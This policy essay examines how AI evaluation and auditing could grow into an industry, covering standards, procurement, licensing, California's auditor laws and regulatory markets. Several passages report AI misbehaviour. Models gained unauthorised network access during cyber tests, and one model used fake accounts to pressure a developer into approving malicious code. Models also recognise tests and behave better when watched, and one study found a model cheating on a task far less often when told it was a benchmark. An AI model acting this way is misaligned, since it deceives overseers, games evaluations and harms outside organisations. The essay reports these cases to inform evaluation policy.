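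Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires publishing their findings. The statement mentions monitoring models in "critical areas", but Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that nobody has defined these areas and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define the necessary qualifications, independence or treatment of conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a large team with access to its unreleased models, or by hiring a consultant who helped design the controls under review. Similarly, seven AI companies promised in 2023 to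 red-team their models, but Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, note that those commitments didn't define red teaming.

The accord may still be useful to evaluators. It should produce up to six contracts a year before the first Illinois audits, and give auditors experience inside companies that few outsiders have seen. Its subject also makes an auditor's mistakes easier to discover. If a model breaks into another company's network, the victim may well notice and complain, and the developer's auditor will then have to explain what it missed. An auditor who overlooked a gradual loss of control over internal research would be much less likely to hear about it.

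### Government purchasing and existing law

A government that buys AI can make testing a condition of the sale without passing a new law. Ho and colleagues begin with a law school that was about to license an AI product under a contract that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A US federal agency could hardly have accepted such a clause for a high-stakes system, because its purchasing rules require it to keep its ability to test what it buys.

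The rules date from April 2025 and apply to "high-impact" AI. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and assess its likely effects in writing, and it must then keep monitoring the system. The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's categories of risky AI but kept most of these requirements, so purchasing rules may be more durable than they seem. In 2024, federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI and labelled more than 10 per cent of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

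Ho and colleagues argue that existing law already gives US agencies the mandate, authority and framework to evaluate the AI they use much better. Agencies have long had to measure how well their programmes perform, gather evidence on whether policies work and check the quality of what they buy. A benefits office that uses AI to assess claims could therefore run a randomised trial this year to compare decisions made with and without the software.

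The argument is persuasive for federal agencies, and it removes a common excuse for waiting. It does less for an evaluation industry, because agencies can do the testing themselves, and the independent reviewer that the law requires for the impact assessment can work for the same agency. The laws on programme performance also bind governments, not private hospitals or frontier developers, although Ho and colleagues hope that private buyers will learn from them. Ho and colleagues treat independence and resources as the main unsolved problems, and Local Law 144 illustrates the problem of authority without resources.

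Unlike most regulators, government buyers use the product, which helps them judge an evaluation of it. If an agency's new software performs much worse on real claims than it did in the evaluator's test, the agency's staff will see the errors and appeals. They may not trace the problem to a bad test, but they have the records to do it.

### Customers and investors

Private customers can require evaluations in their contracts. Large companies already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the supplier protects customers' data. No general law requires one, but a supplier without it may lose the sale. The US accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer a joint service. According to Desai, the service combines the SOC 2 examination with technical tests that the evaluators repeat every quarter. Contract requirements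 could create much more work for evaluators than the frontier audits, because thousands of companies sell AI products to other companies.

A contract requirement is weak if the buyer who asks for the report may never read it. Desai wants buyers to know who did the assessment, what expertise they had, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. A hospital group with its own AI staff could use that information, but a surgery with four doctors would probably file the report without checking it. Even highly paid professionals can be casual about measurement. Ho and colleagues describe a leading US law firm that tried out an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorous figures on whether it made lawyers more productive.

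Surgeries would do better to buy together. If 500 of them jointly required a test of how many emergencies Callboard misses, each would pay only £120 towards the £60,000 version, and they could hire someone who knew how to interpret the result. They could also compare the result with what later happened to their patients, which would expose an evaluator whose tests were too easy.

Investors have more money at stake and better advisers. They were the first customers for financial audits in the nineteenth century, and an investor in an AI developer might reasonably want an outsider to check its claims about safety. There is little sign that investors insist on such a check. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. A warning protects a company against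 complaints that it hid a risk, and it costs much less than paying somebody to measure the risk.

An investor's interest is also narrower than the public's. Shareholders lose money if a model causes a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban, so they have a reason to want evaluations of those dangers. But if a patient waits at home because Callboard put a message in the wrong pile, shareholders may never hear about it, and the share price won't change.

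## What evaluators check against

Most of the finished standards for AI cover only how a company organises its work. An auditor can use them to check whether Callboard's maker has a plan for testing its product, but they are little help in measuring how many emergencies Callboard misses or deciding how many misses are acceptable.

These problems need different kinds of standard. A *management-system standard* sets requirements for a company's processes. A *test-method standard* describes how to measure a property of a product. An *outcome threshold* sets the result a product must reach.

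### Checking for help with cyberattacks

Suppose an AI model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computer network.

A management-system standard would require the developer to put somebody in charge of a given risk, test for it before each release and keep the results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has rules of this type. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that developers must assign four jobs: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in those jobs enough money, information and computing power. An auditor can check all this with interviews and records. But a developer could fill every post and run every test, find that its model posed a serious risk, and release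 it anyway.

A test-method standard would set out which simulated network to attack, how much time and computing power the model gets, how many attempts it makes and what counts as a break-in. It would also have to specify whether safeguards are on, such as the filters that block dangerous requests in a released product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that cyber evaluations normally run without them, so the results show what the model could do if someone got round the filters, not what an ordinary customer could do with it. A report is of little use unless it states whether the safeguards were on.

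The method must also protect bystanders. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Standards are well suited to routine requirements such as checking the connection before a test starts.

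An outcome threshold might bar the release of any model that takes over the simulated network in more than one of 20 attempts. Developers now write their own thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On cyberattacks, the card's summary compares the model with its predecessors and reports that it matches or beats Mythos 5. This comparison helps track progress, but it can't show whether either model is too dangerous to release.

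### What exists in late 2026

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Available since December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | How certifiers check organisations against 42001 | Available since July 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the EU AI Act | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| Other European standards for high-risk AI | Risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and other subjects | In development |
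| European standards for general-purpose models | – | The Commission had requested none by October 2026 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages AI risks | Voluntary guidance, available since January 2023 |

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own performance, but it largely chooses its own targets. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know. A few technical documents cover measurement. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, describes how to measure the performance of classification systems such as Callboard, but it sets no pass mark.

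An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough in Europe. The EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the AI Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, whose draft defined quality as compliance with the Act's obligations. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. They adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

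The presumption of conformity covers only the duties that a standard deals with, which for EN 18286 means having a quality-management system. Callboard's maker could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still have to show by other means that Callboard was accurate enough. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), the British standards body's announcement of its own edition, is therefore too broad when it promises "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act".

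Nearly all the other European standards are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that too. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC called for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the expected date for several of them and reports that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they aren't ready.

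The main duties for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027, so even delivering the later standards in April would leave companies only about eight months. The Commission's review would take up some of that time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked it against the Act. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the later standards took as long, companies would have about five months to use them.

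American standards work is voluntary. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, mentions NIST's "Zero Drafts", which are meant to speed up standard-setting by giving committees a text to start from. The article also lists voluntary testing arrangements that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The tests these arrangements produce can become standards only if someone publishes the methods so that other laboratories can repeat them.

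The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the U.S. Senate in February, would give CAISI a basis in law and duties that include cataloguing existing AI metrics and testing how well they work. Few projects would help the field more, and a government centre could do this work without worrying about losing a client. But CAISI is so weak now that it would need rebuilding first.

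Some evaluators write their own rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that, during a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In response, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. It had reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. AISI changed its rules faster than any standards committee could, but other laboratories don't have to follow them.

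### Who can afford to write standards

Employers pay the experts who draft AI standards. The work is slow, and Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, which works on AI standards, gives several reasons for the European delays. The committee, JTC 21, is one of the largest in memory and has to reach consensus. The Commission also asked it for standards on subjects with "no existing state of the art". In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith adds that the hundreds of experts involved have argued heatedly about working methods and the rules on who may take part.

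Sending an engineer to the committee one day a week for three years, at £500 a day, would cost Callboard's maker about £69,000, more than the £60,000 price of a full test of Callboard. A frontier developer could easily afford to send ten engineers. Reading the documents also costs money, though much less. DIN (2026), the German standards body, charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286.

Who attends may affect what the committee writes. A developer can often satisfy a management-system standard by improving its procedures and paperwork, but to meet a threshold it may have to withhold a model. Certifiers can sell the same kind of management audit to companies in every sector, so both have a commercial reason to start with processes. Another, more innocent explanation is that people can agree on a process much more easily than on an acceptable number of missed emergencies.

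Outsiders have trouble judging which explanation is right. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complainant had questioned the committee's mix of experts and its openness, according to an earlier document from the European Ombudsman. The Commission's October proposal to speed up standards would also widen smaller firms' participation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but a right to attend won't help Callboard's maker much if it can't spare the engineer.

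### Is the science too young?

The main objection to writing test methods and thresholds now is that nobody knows how to measure the right things well enough. A bad standard would then lead every laboratory to repeat one laboratory's mistake and issue certificates based on it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts, supports the objection. According to the roadmap article, the report concludes that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, either because scores are inflated or test conditions differ from real ones. Callboard might catch 98 per cent of emergencies in tidy test messages but only 90 per cent in messages that frightened patients type at night, in which case it would miss five times as many as its certificate suggested.

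Advanced models can also recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to coverage of AISI's findings by the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026).

A model can consider that possibility and carry on as usual, so the 96 per cent doesn't measure how misleading the results are. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a closer measure from Anthropic, which found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. An AI judge made these ratings from readings of the models' internal activity. But cheema complains that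 Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. The experiment gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, at 57 and 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with flaws it could exploit, though, so a standard made up of obvious traps could give it a much better mark for honesty than it deserved.

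Experienced testers can disagree about what a good score means. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related experiment by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be, and models tended to answer AI companies' employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

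Methods for whole audits are no more settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits that extend beyond the AI model to the software, people and organisations around it. About two-thirds of the documents only conceptualised or proposed an audit. At most two (fewer than 5 per cent) cited an established standard or certification. The 58 documents together contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess.

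These figures mostly describe academic work available by late 2024, and the review excluded ISO and IEEE standards, so they are better evidence about research than about the audits that companies buy. Davis and colleagues also found papers that claimed to audit a system but measured only the model. An auditor who made that mistake with Callboard would learn whether messages reached the right pile, but not whether anyone then sent the ambulance.

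Poor measurement limits how large a useful evaluation industry can become. A surgery has no good reason to pay £60,000 for a score that doesn't predict what will happen to its patients, and an insurer can't use that score to set a premium. To justify much more spending, evaluators would have to show that products with better scores do less harm. They could rank ten systems like Callboard by test score, then rank them again by how many missed emergencies surgeries find for each system over the next year. If the two rankings barely matched, a standards committee should fix the test before arguing about the pass mark.

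### How far the older precedents go

Older industries started before their methods were settled. Congress required audits before auditors routinely checked warehouses, and the National Electrical Code came only three years after William Merrill's first test report. In both cases, people improved the rules after failures exposed gaps in them.

That is a good argument for management-system standards, which don't depend on a mature science, and for rules on reporting. A laboratory can already state which version it tested, how many times it ran each task and whether the safeguards were on. Even if every current test turned out to be poor, other researchers could use those details to work out what had gone wrong.

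The precedent is weaker for measurement. Merrill had instruments that measured volts, amperes and ohms, units an international congress had defined in 1881. Evaluators have no unit for how much a model helps with a cyberattack, and a score of 60 per cent on one test may mean something quite different from 60 per cent on another. A model may also behave better when it is being tested, a problem Merrill did not have with faulty switches.

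Some newer products have done that. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution during it. The EU now requires tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that AI testers similarly need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling would probably work well for Callboard, because emergencies arrive every day, but it is a poor substitute for cyberattack evaluations, which are supposed to give a warning before the first hospital loses its network.

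Thresholds are the riskiest part to standardise early. An official pass mark could protect a developer from blame for a model that later proved dangerous. But every release already implies a threshold, and without a public one the developer sets it alone. It would be better to publish a provisional threshold, with reasons and an expiry date, than to make a guess permanent or leave the decision to the developer.

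### Quick revisions and training to the test

A standard for AI could have two parts that change at different speeds. The main text would contain the rules on records, access and statistics. Annexes would contain the tasks and thresholds, and a smaller committee would revise them every few months. Each certificate would list the version of each part, such as Callboard 4.2 and annex 7.

The European system isn't designed for this, because each new edition of a harmonised standard needs another review and another reference in the Official Journal. The law could refer only to the main text and leave the annexes to the committee, but then a few experts could change what the law requires in practice. That would make the ombudswoman's request for transparency even more important.

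Revising the test often would also cost Callboard's maker money and make it harder for surgeries to compare this year's score with last year's. Evaluators could make the comparison easier by running a few older systems on each new version.

A fixed test has the opposite problem, because manufacturers learn to pass it. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-testing group that insurers fund, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating on that side. The test had made drivers safer, but the rating was a poor guide to the front passenger's safety.

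Training to the test is much easier with software. If Callboard's maker had the 400 test messages, it could train the system until it caught all 80 emergencies, and patients might be no safer. Evaluators can publish the method and a few sample messages, keep the rest secret, and regularly replace the secret ones. But an independent reviewer must be able to inspect the secret messages, in case the doctors' agreed answers are wrong. Callboard also sends each message to a model on a frontier developer's servers, so the evaluator would need a binding promise that the developer won't keep the test messages or train on them.

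## Who decides which evaluators are competent

Suppose two doctors and a programmer open a small firm that tests products like Callboard. They write their own secret test messages and agree on the correct answers among themselves. A surgery can't easily tell whether the firm is competent, and Callboard's maker may prefer an incompetent one, so somebody else has to vouch for it. US lawmakers have begun to decide who that should be, and so far their answers differ.

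### Registers, accreditation, licences and exams

*Registration* puts the firm on a public list, where a surgery can look up who runs the firm and where to send a complaint. But if anyone can join by filling in a form and paying a fee, being on the list doesn't show that the firm can run a test.

*Accreditation* goes further, because an accreditor examines the firm before vouching for it and re-examines it later. It is usually voluntary, so an unaccredited rival can stay in business. It also requires a standard to check the firm against. As long as nobody knows how well test scores predict harm to patients, an accreditor can confirm that the firm follows its method, but not that the method is valid.

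*Licensing* is stronger because the state can keep incompetent firms out and close bad ones by withdrawing their licences. But strict requirements reduce the number of evaluators and raise prices, and if a licence is easy to get, bad evaluators can use it to look credible to clients. Licensing also doesn't ensure that anyone checks the work. American accountants had licences for decades before anyone routinely inspected their audits.

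*Personal certification* belongs to an individual. The programmer might pass an exam in AI auditing, which would show what the programmer knew that day. The certificate wouldn't stop the firm from rushing the work or hiding a bad result, and the programmer would keep it after leaving the firm.

### Making AI auditing a profession

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or professional training. The interviewees broadly agreed that people who do this work need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them. Some also complained that standards can narrow the scope of an audit. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are, but if the people likely to set an exam for AI auditors disagree about what it should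 cover, a single exam is some way off.

The paper recommends separate tracks instead, because auditing a bank's AI takes different knowledge from auditing a social network's. In the firm that tests Callboard, one doctor might qualify in medical software and the programmer in evaluation methods. The paper also recommends that the field develop shared norms and an ethical culture, as medicine and law have done. But doctors and lawyers can also lose the right to practise, whereas an AI auditor who loses a voluntary certificate can go on auditing. Certification has force only if the law or a large customer requires it, and the interviewees likewise expected regulation and market pressure to do the most to turn AI auditing into a profession.

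### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments should license private regulators. Besides evaluating the companies it supervises, a private regulator could write requirements for them, monitor them and punish violations. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark at Anthropic, which could itself have to buy a private regulator's services. They first published the idea in December 2019.

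Their first premise is that governments can't turn a goal such as safe AI into technical rules quickly or well enough. AI systems solve problems that people can't, so their answers are hard to check, and users use the systems in ways the designers never considered. Most governments that have tried to regulate AI have therefore left the details to standards bodies outside government.

But many of those details are political. Suppose Callboard could save every surgery ten hours of a doctor's time a week but would miss one more emergency in every thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on values, and a committee of industry engineers has no mandate to decide it. Hadfield and Clark call this the "democratic deficit" of industry standards.

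One proposal is to split the job between the government and private regulators. The government sets the required outcome, which can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators must show that they can achieve the outcome to get a licence. The law requires companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator but lets them choose which one.

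Competition is supposed to push private regulators to invest in better methods. For example, a private regulator might build software that constantly samples a bank's transactions to check how the bank's AI is performing. Hadfield and Clark think that such tools are essential and that the public sector is unlikely to build them. A private regulator could also hold licences from many countries and adapt its service to the outcomes each country requires.

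Competition could reward leniency, since a company that has to buy regulation may look for the least demanding kind. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the regulators against the required outcome. That could work for Callboard. Suppose the government allows sorting systems to miss 2 per cent of emergencies, and the clients of one lenient regulator miss 3 per cent. Over 1,000 emergencies, they would miss about 30 instead of 20. If their true rate were 2 per cent, they would miss that many by chance only about one time in 50. Officials would need surgeries to report what happened to their patients, but wouldn't need to know how Callboard works.

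The same check fails for disasters that haven't happened yet. If no model has ever helped anyone build a biological weapon, the strictest regulator and the most lenient one have the same record. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, but the argument's premise is that governments lack that kind of skill.

Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance, and they allow principles where numerical targets won't work. But somebody has to decide what a principle such as "reasonably low" means, and if the private regulator decides, the democratic deficit returns.

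The design reduces the expertise a government needs, because private firms develop the technical methods, but officials still need enough expertise to check the results. The Federal Aviation Administration had about 45 people supervising the roughly 1,500 in Boeing's delegated programme, and it didn't understand the 737 MAX's flight-control software well enough to judge Boeing's proposed checks.

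Legal services in England and Wales already work a little like this. The Legal Services Board oversees several regulators that are independent of government, and some firms can choose between them. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. A year later, a review for the Board concluded that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. A supervisor can therefore expose a weak regulator, but in this case it did so only after the clients' money had gone missing.

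### California's two laws

California has adopted the idea of state-approved private auditors but does not require anyone to buy their services. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

One of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. The doctors' firm could still send Callboard its test messages without registering if a surgery only wanted to see the results, but it would have to register before auditing whether Callboard's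 maker had the controls that a California law required.

The agency doesn't have to test applicants, even though the ban makes this look like licensing. Applicants supply their contact details, any accreditations, and a description of up to 500 words. They also explain what standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, and they pay an annual fee.

A registered auditor then has to follow some useful rules:

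- Its team must have the skills for the job between them.
- It can't audit its own work or have a financial interest that would compromise its judgement, though it may charge the client a reasonable fee.
- Its report must list anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence.
- It must keep the evidence behind its findings for at least ten years.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and it can remove the auditor from its register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law requires no routine inspections, so the agency may learn about a bad audit only if somebody complains. Hardly anyone complained under New York City's hiring law.

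The law makes compliance easier for licensed accountants. If they follow their own profession's standards, it treats them as meeting its independence rules, and also its reporting rules if their reports cover the required subjects. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This arrangement avoids duplicate rules, but the board will have to learn how to judge an audit of an AI system.

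The other law, SB 813, creates a more select category of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to publish criteria for choosing IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and explain its measurements, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company it assesses. Applicants must also describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use.

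The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for problems such as false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report once a year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. But the law doesn't require the agency to inspect an IVO's finished assessments, and it sets no deadline for approving the first IVO.

No one has to hire an approved evaluator, either. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis from July, found that no bill requiring independent AI audits had yet become law in the state, despite many attempts. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards such requirements, and predicted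 that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Until California requires audits, companies will have little reason to use the evaluators it approves.

### The case against a California regime

SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature. In an early version, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and certified developers would have had some protection in court (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A later version proposed a state commission that would publish two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for more advanced safety.

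The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have enough expertise to oversee standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and tells the agency to consider existing standards, but the agency still needs to find that expertise. It must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some of the advice on choosing evaluators will come from employees of companies those evaluators may check.

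The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed the whole approach. BSA (2025) argued that AI auditing was immature, that an earlier version of AB 1405, combined with another bill, would cut short the development of global standards, and that impact assessments were a better tool. In August 2026, BSA (2026) complained that the two bills "put the cart before the horse" by creating a California-specific regime before the necessary infrastructure existed. The objection deserves an answer on its merits, even though BSA's members include companies that might have to pay for audits.

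The immaturity of AI auditing is a weak reason to reject a register that opens in 2029. Auditors have little reason to build a mature profession if lawmakers won't set any rules until one exists. In their letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology associations described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and asked for independent, certified auditors who face consequences for misconduct. Rules like California's are one way to start producing such auditors.

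The better argument is that approval could fragment across states. TechNet, another trade association, pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. If all three states approved their own evaluators, the doctors' firm might have to apply three times to do the same test. Accreditation agreements solved this problem for laboratories that test toasters. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable and to avoid duplicate audits, but neither California law expressly accepts another state's approval of an evaluator.

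### Virginia's study and the federal draft

Virginia chose to study the question first. A law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether a framework for IVOs was feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider the risks from AI used in Virginia, whether anyone could measure them, what other states were doing and what a scheme would cost. If it favoured the idea, it also had to consider licensing and whether a state agency could run the scheme. Asking whether the risks are measurable should come before designing a licence, because the answer determines what an examiner can test.

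The strictest licence appears in the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large frontier developers to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its audit methods, how it would get problems fixed and how it would keep up with new technology. CAISI's director could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models the IVO audited. The draft defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each.

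This is close to what Hadfield and Clark propose. The government sets the outcome, private firms need a licence and customers have to buy from them. The measurement problem is acute here. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of enabling an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is a tenth of one life, which the benefits of almost any popular model would outweigh. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 100 lives and the decision is much harder. Evaluators have no test that can reliably tell those two models apart. A director who took the wording literally might therefore license nobody, while a more lenient one would have to take the applicants' plans largely on trust.

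The draft is better on what happens after licensing. CAISI could demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, and order a new audit to check the findings. An IVO would have to report within seven days of learning that an earlier conclusion no longer held, a deadline that suits products that change every few weeks. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it misled CAISI, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology, or if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection.

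CAISI is far too weak to do this work now. The draft authorises $100 million a year for it for three years and lets it charge fees. But the audit requirement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If developers took the full first year to hire an IVO, the law would guarantee only about two years of business, which gives people little reason to set up a firm and train specialists.

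For the same three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use after release. Illinois's audit requirement covers a developer's safety framework and internal controls, so lawyers would probably argue over how much of it the draft would override.

### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

The licences in the federal draft treat an evaluator as either competent or not. Brundage and colleagues propose grading both auditors and audits, because a skilled auditor with little access may learn less than an average one with full access.

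The paper divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This is the best that current practice achieves, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At the second level, which the paper sets as the near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them so.

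A developer might claim that its model can't help criminals break into hospital networks. A first-level auditor might test that model and read the developer's description of its safeguards. A second-level auditor might also interview the security staff and ask about models used only inside the company. A fourth-level auditor would have to be able to tell whether the developer was hiding a more dangerous model. These levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the model is, so a model could fail a second-level audit badly. Developers will still be tempted to advertise the level of an audit as evidence that their model is safe.

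The proposed audits cover much more than the catastrophes in the federal draft. They include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as errors that harm users, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Few firms could assess all of these, so the paper proposes a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities, much like the separate tracks Groves and colleagues recommend for individuals. A firm endorsed in cybersecurity could bring in another with expertise in biology.

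Brundage and colleagues want people in the evaluation field to set up this programme. Policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call on AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of how good the audits are.

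The accreditation programme could start sooner because it doesn't need a new law. But several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would be natural applicants, so the field would be setting the standards for its own accreditation. American accountants' reviews of one another had the same weakness before Enron collapsed. The public body should therefore be set up early, before the first accredited firms become too important to lose. It would also need protection from the government, because the PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly new appointments can change an inspector's direction.

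### Five designs compared

Illinois isn't in the table because it has rules for auditors but no system for approving them.

| Design | Who approves | On what criteria | Who inspects afterwards | How an evaluator loses approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Government | Ability to achieve the required outcome | Government audits the results | Government withdraws the licence |
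| California register (AB 1405) | Government Operations Agency | Paperwork and a fee | Nobody routinely; the agency may investigate complaints | Breaking the rules, after a chance to fix or contest the problem |
| California IVOs (SB 813) | Government Operations Agency | Technical expertise, sound methods and independence | No inspections required; IVOs report yearly | Under procedures due by January 2028 |
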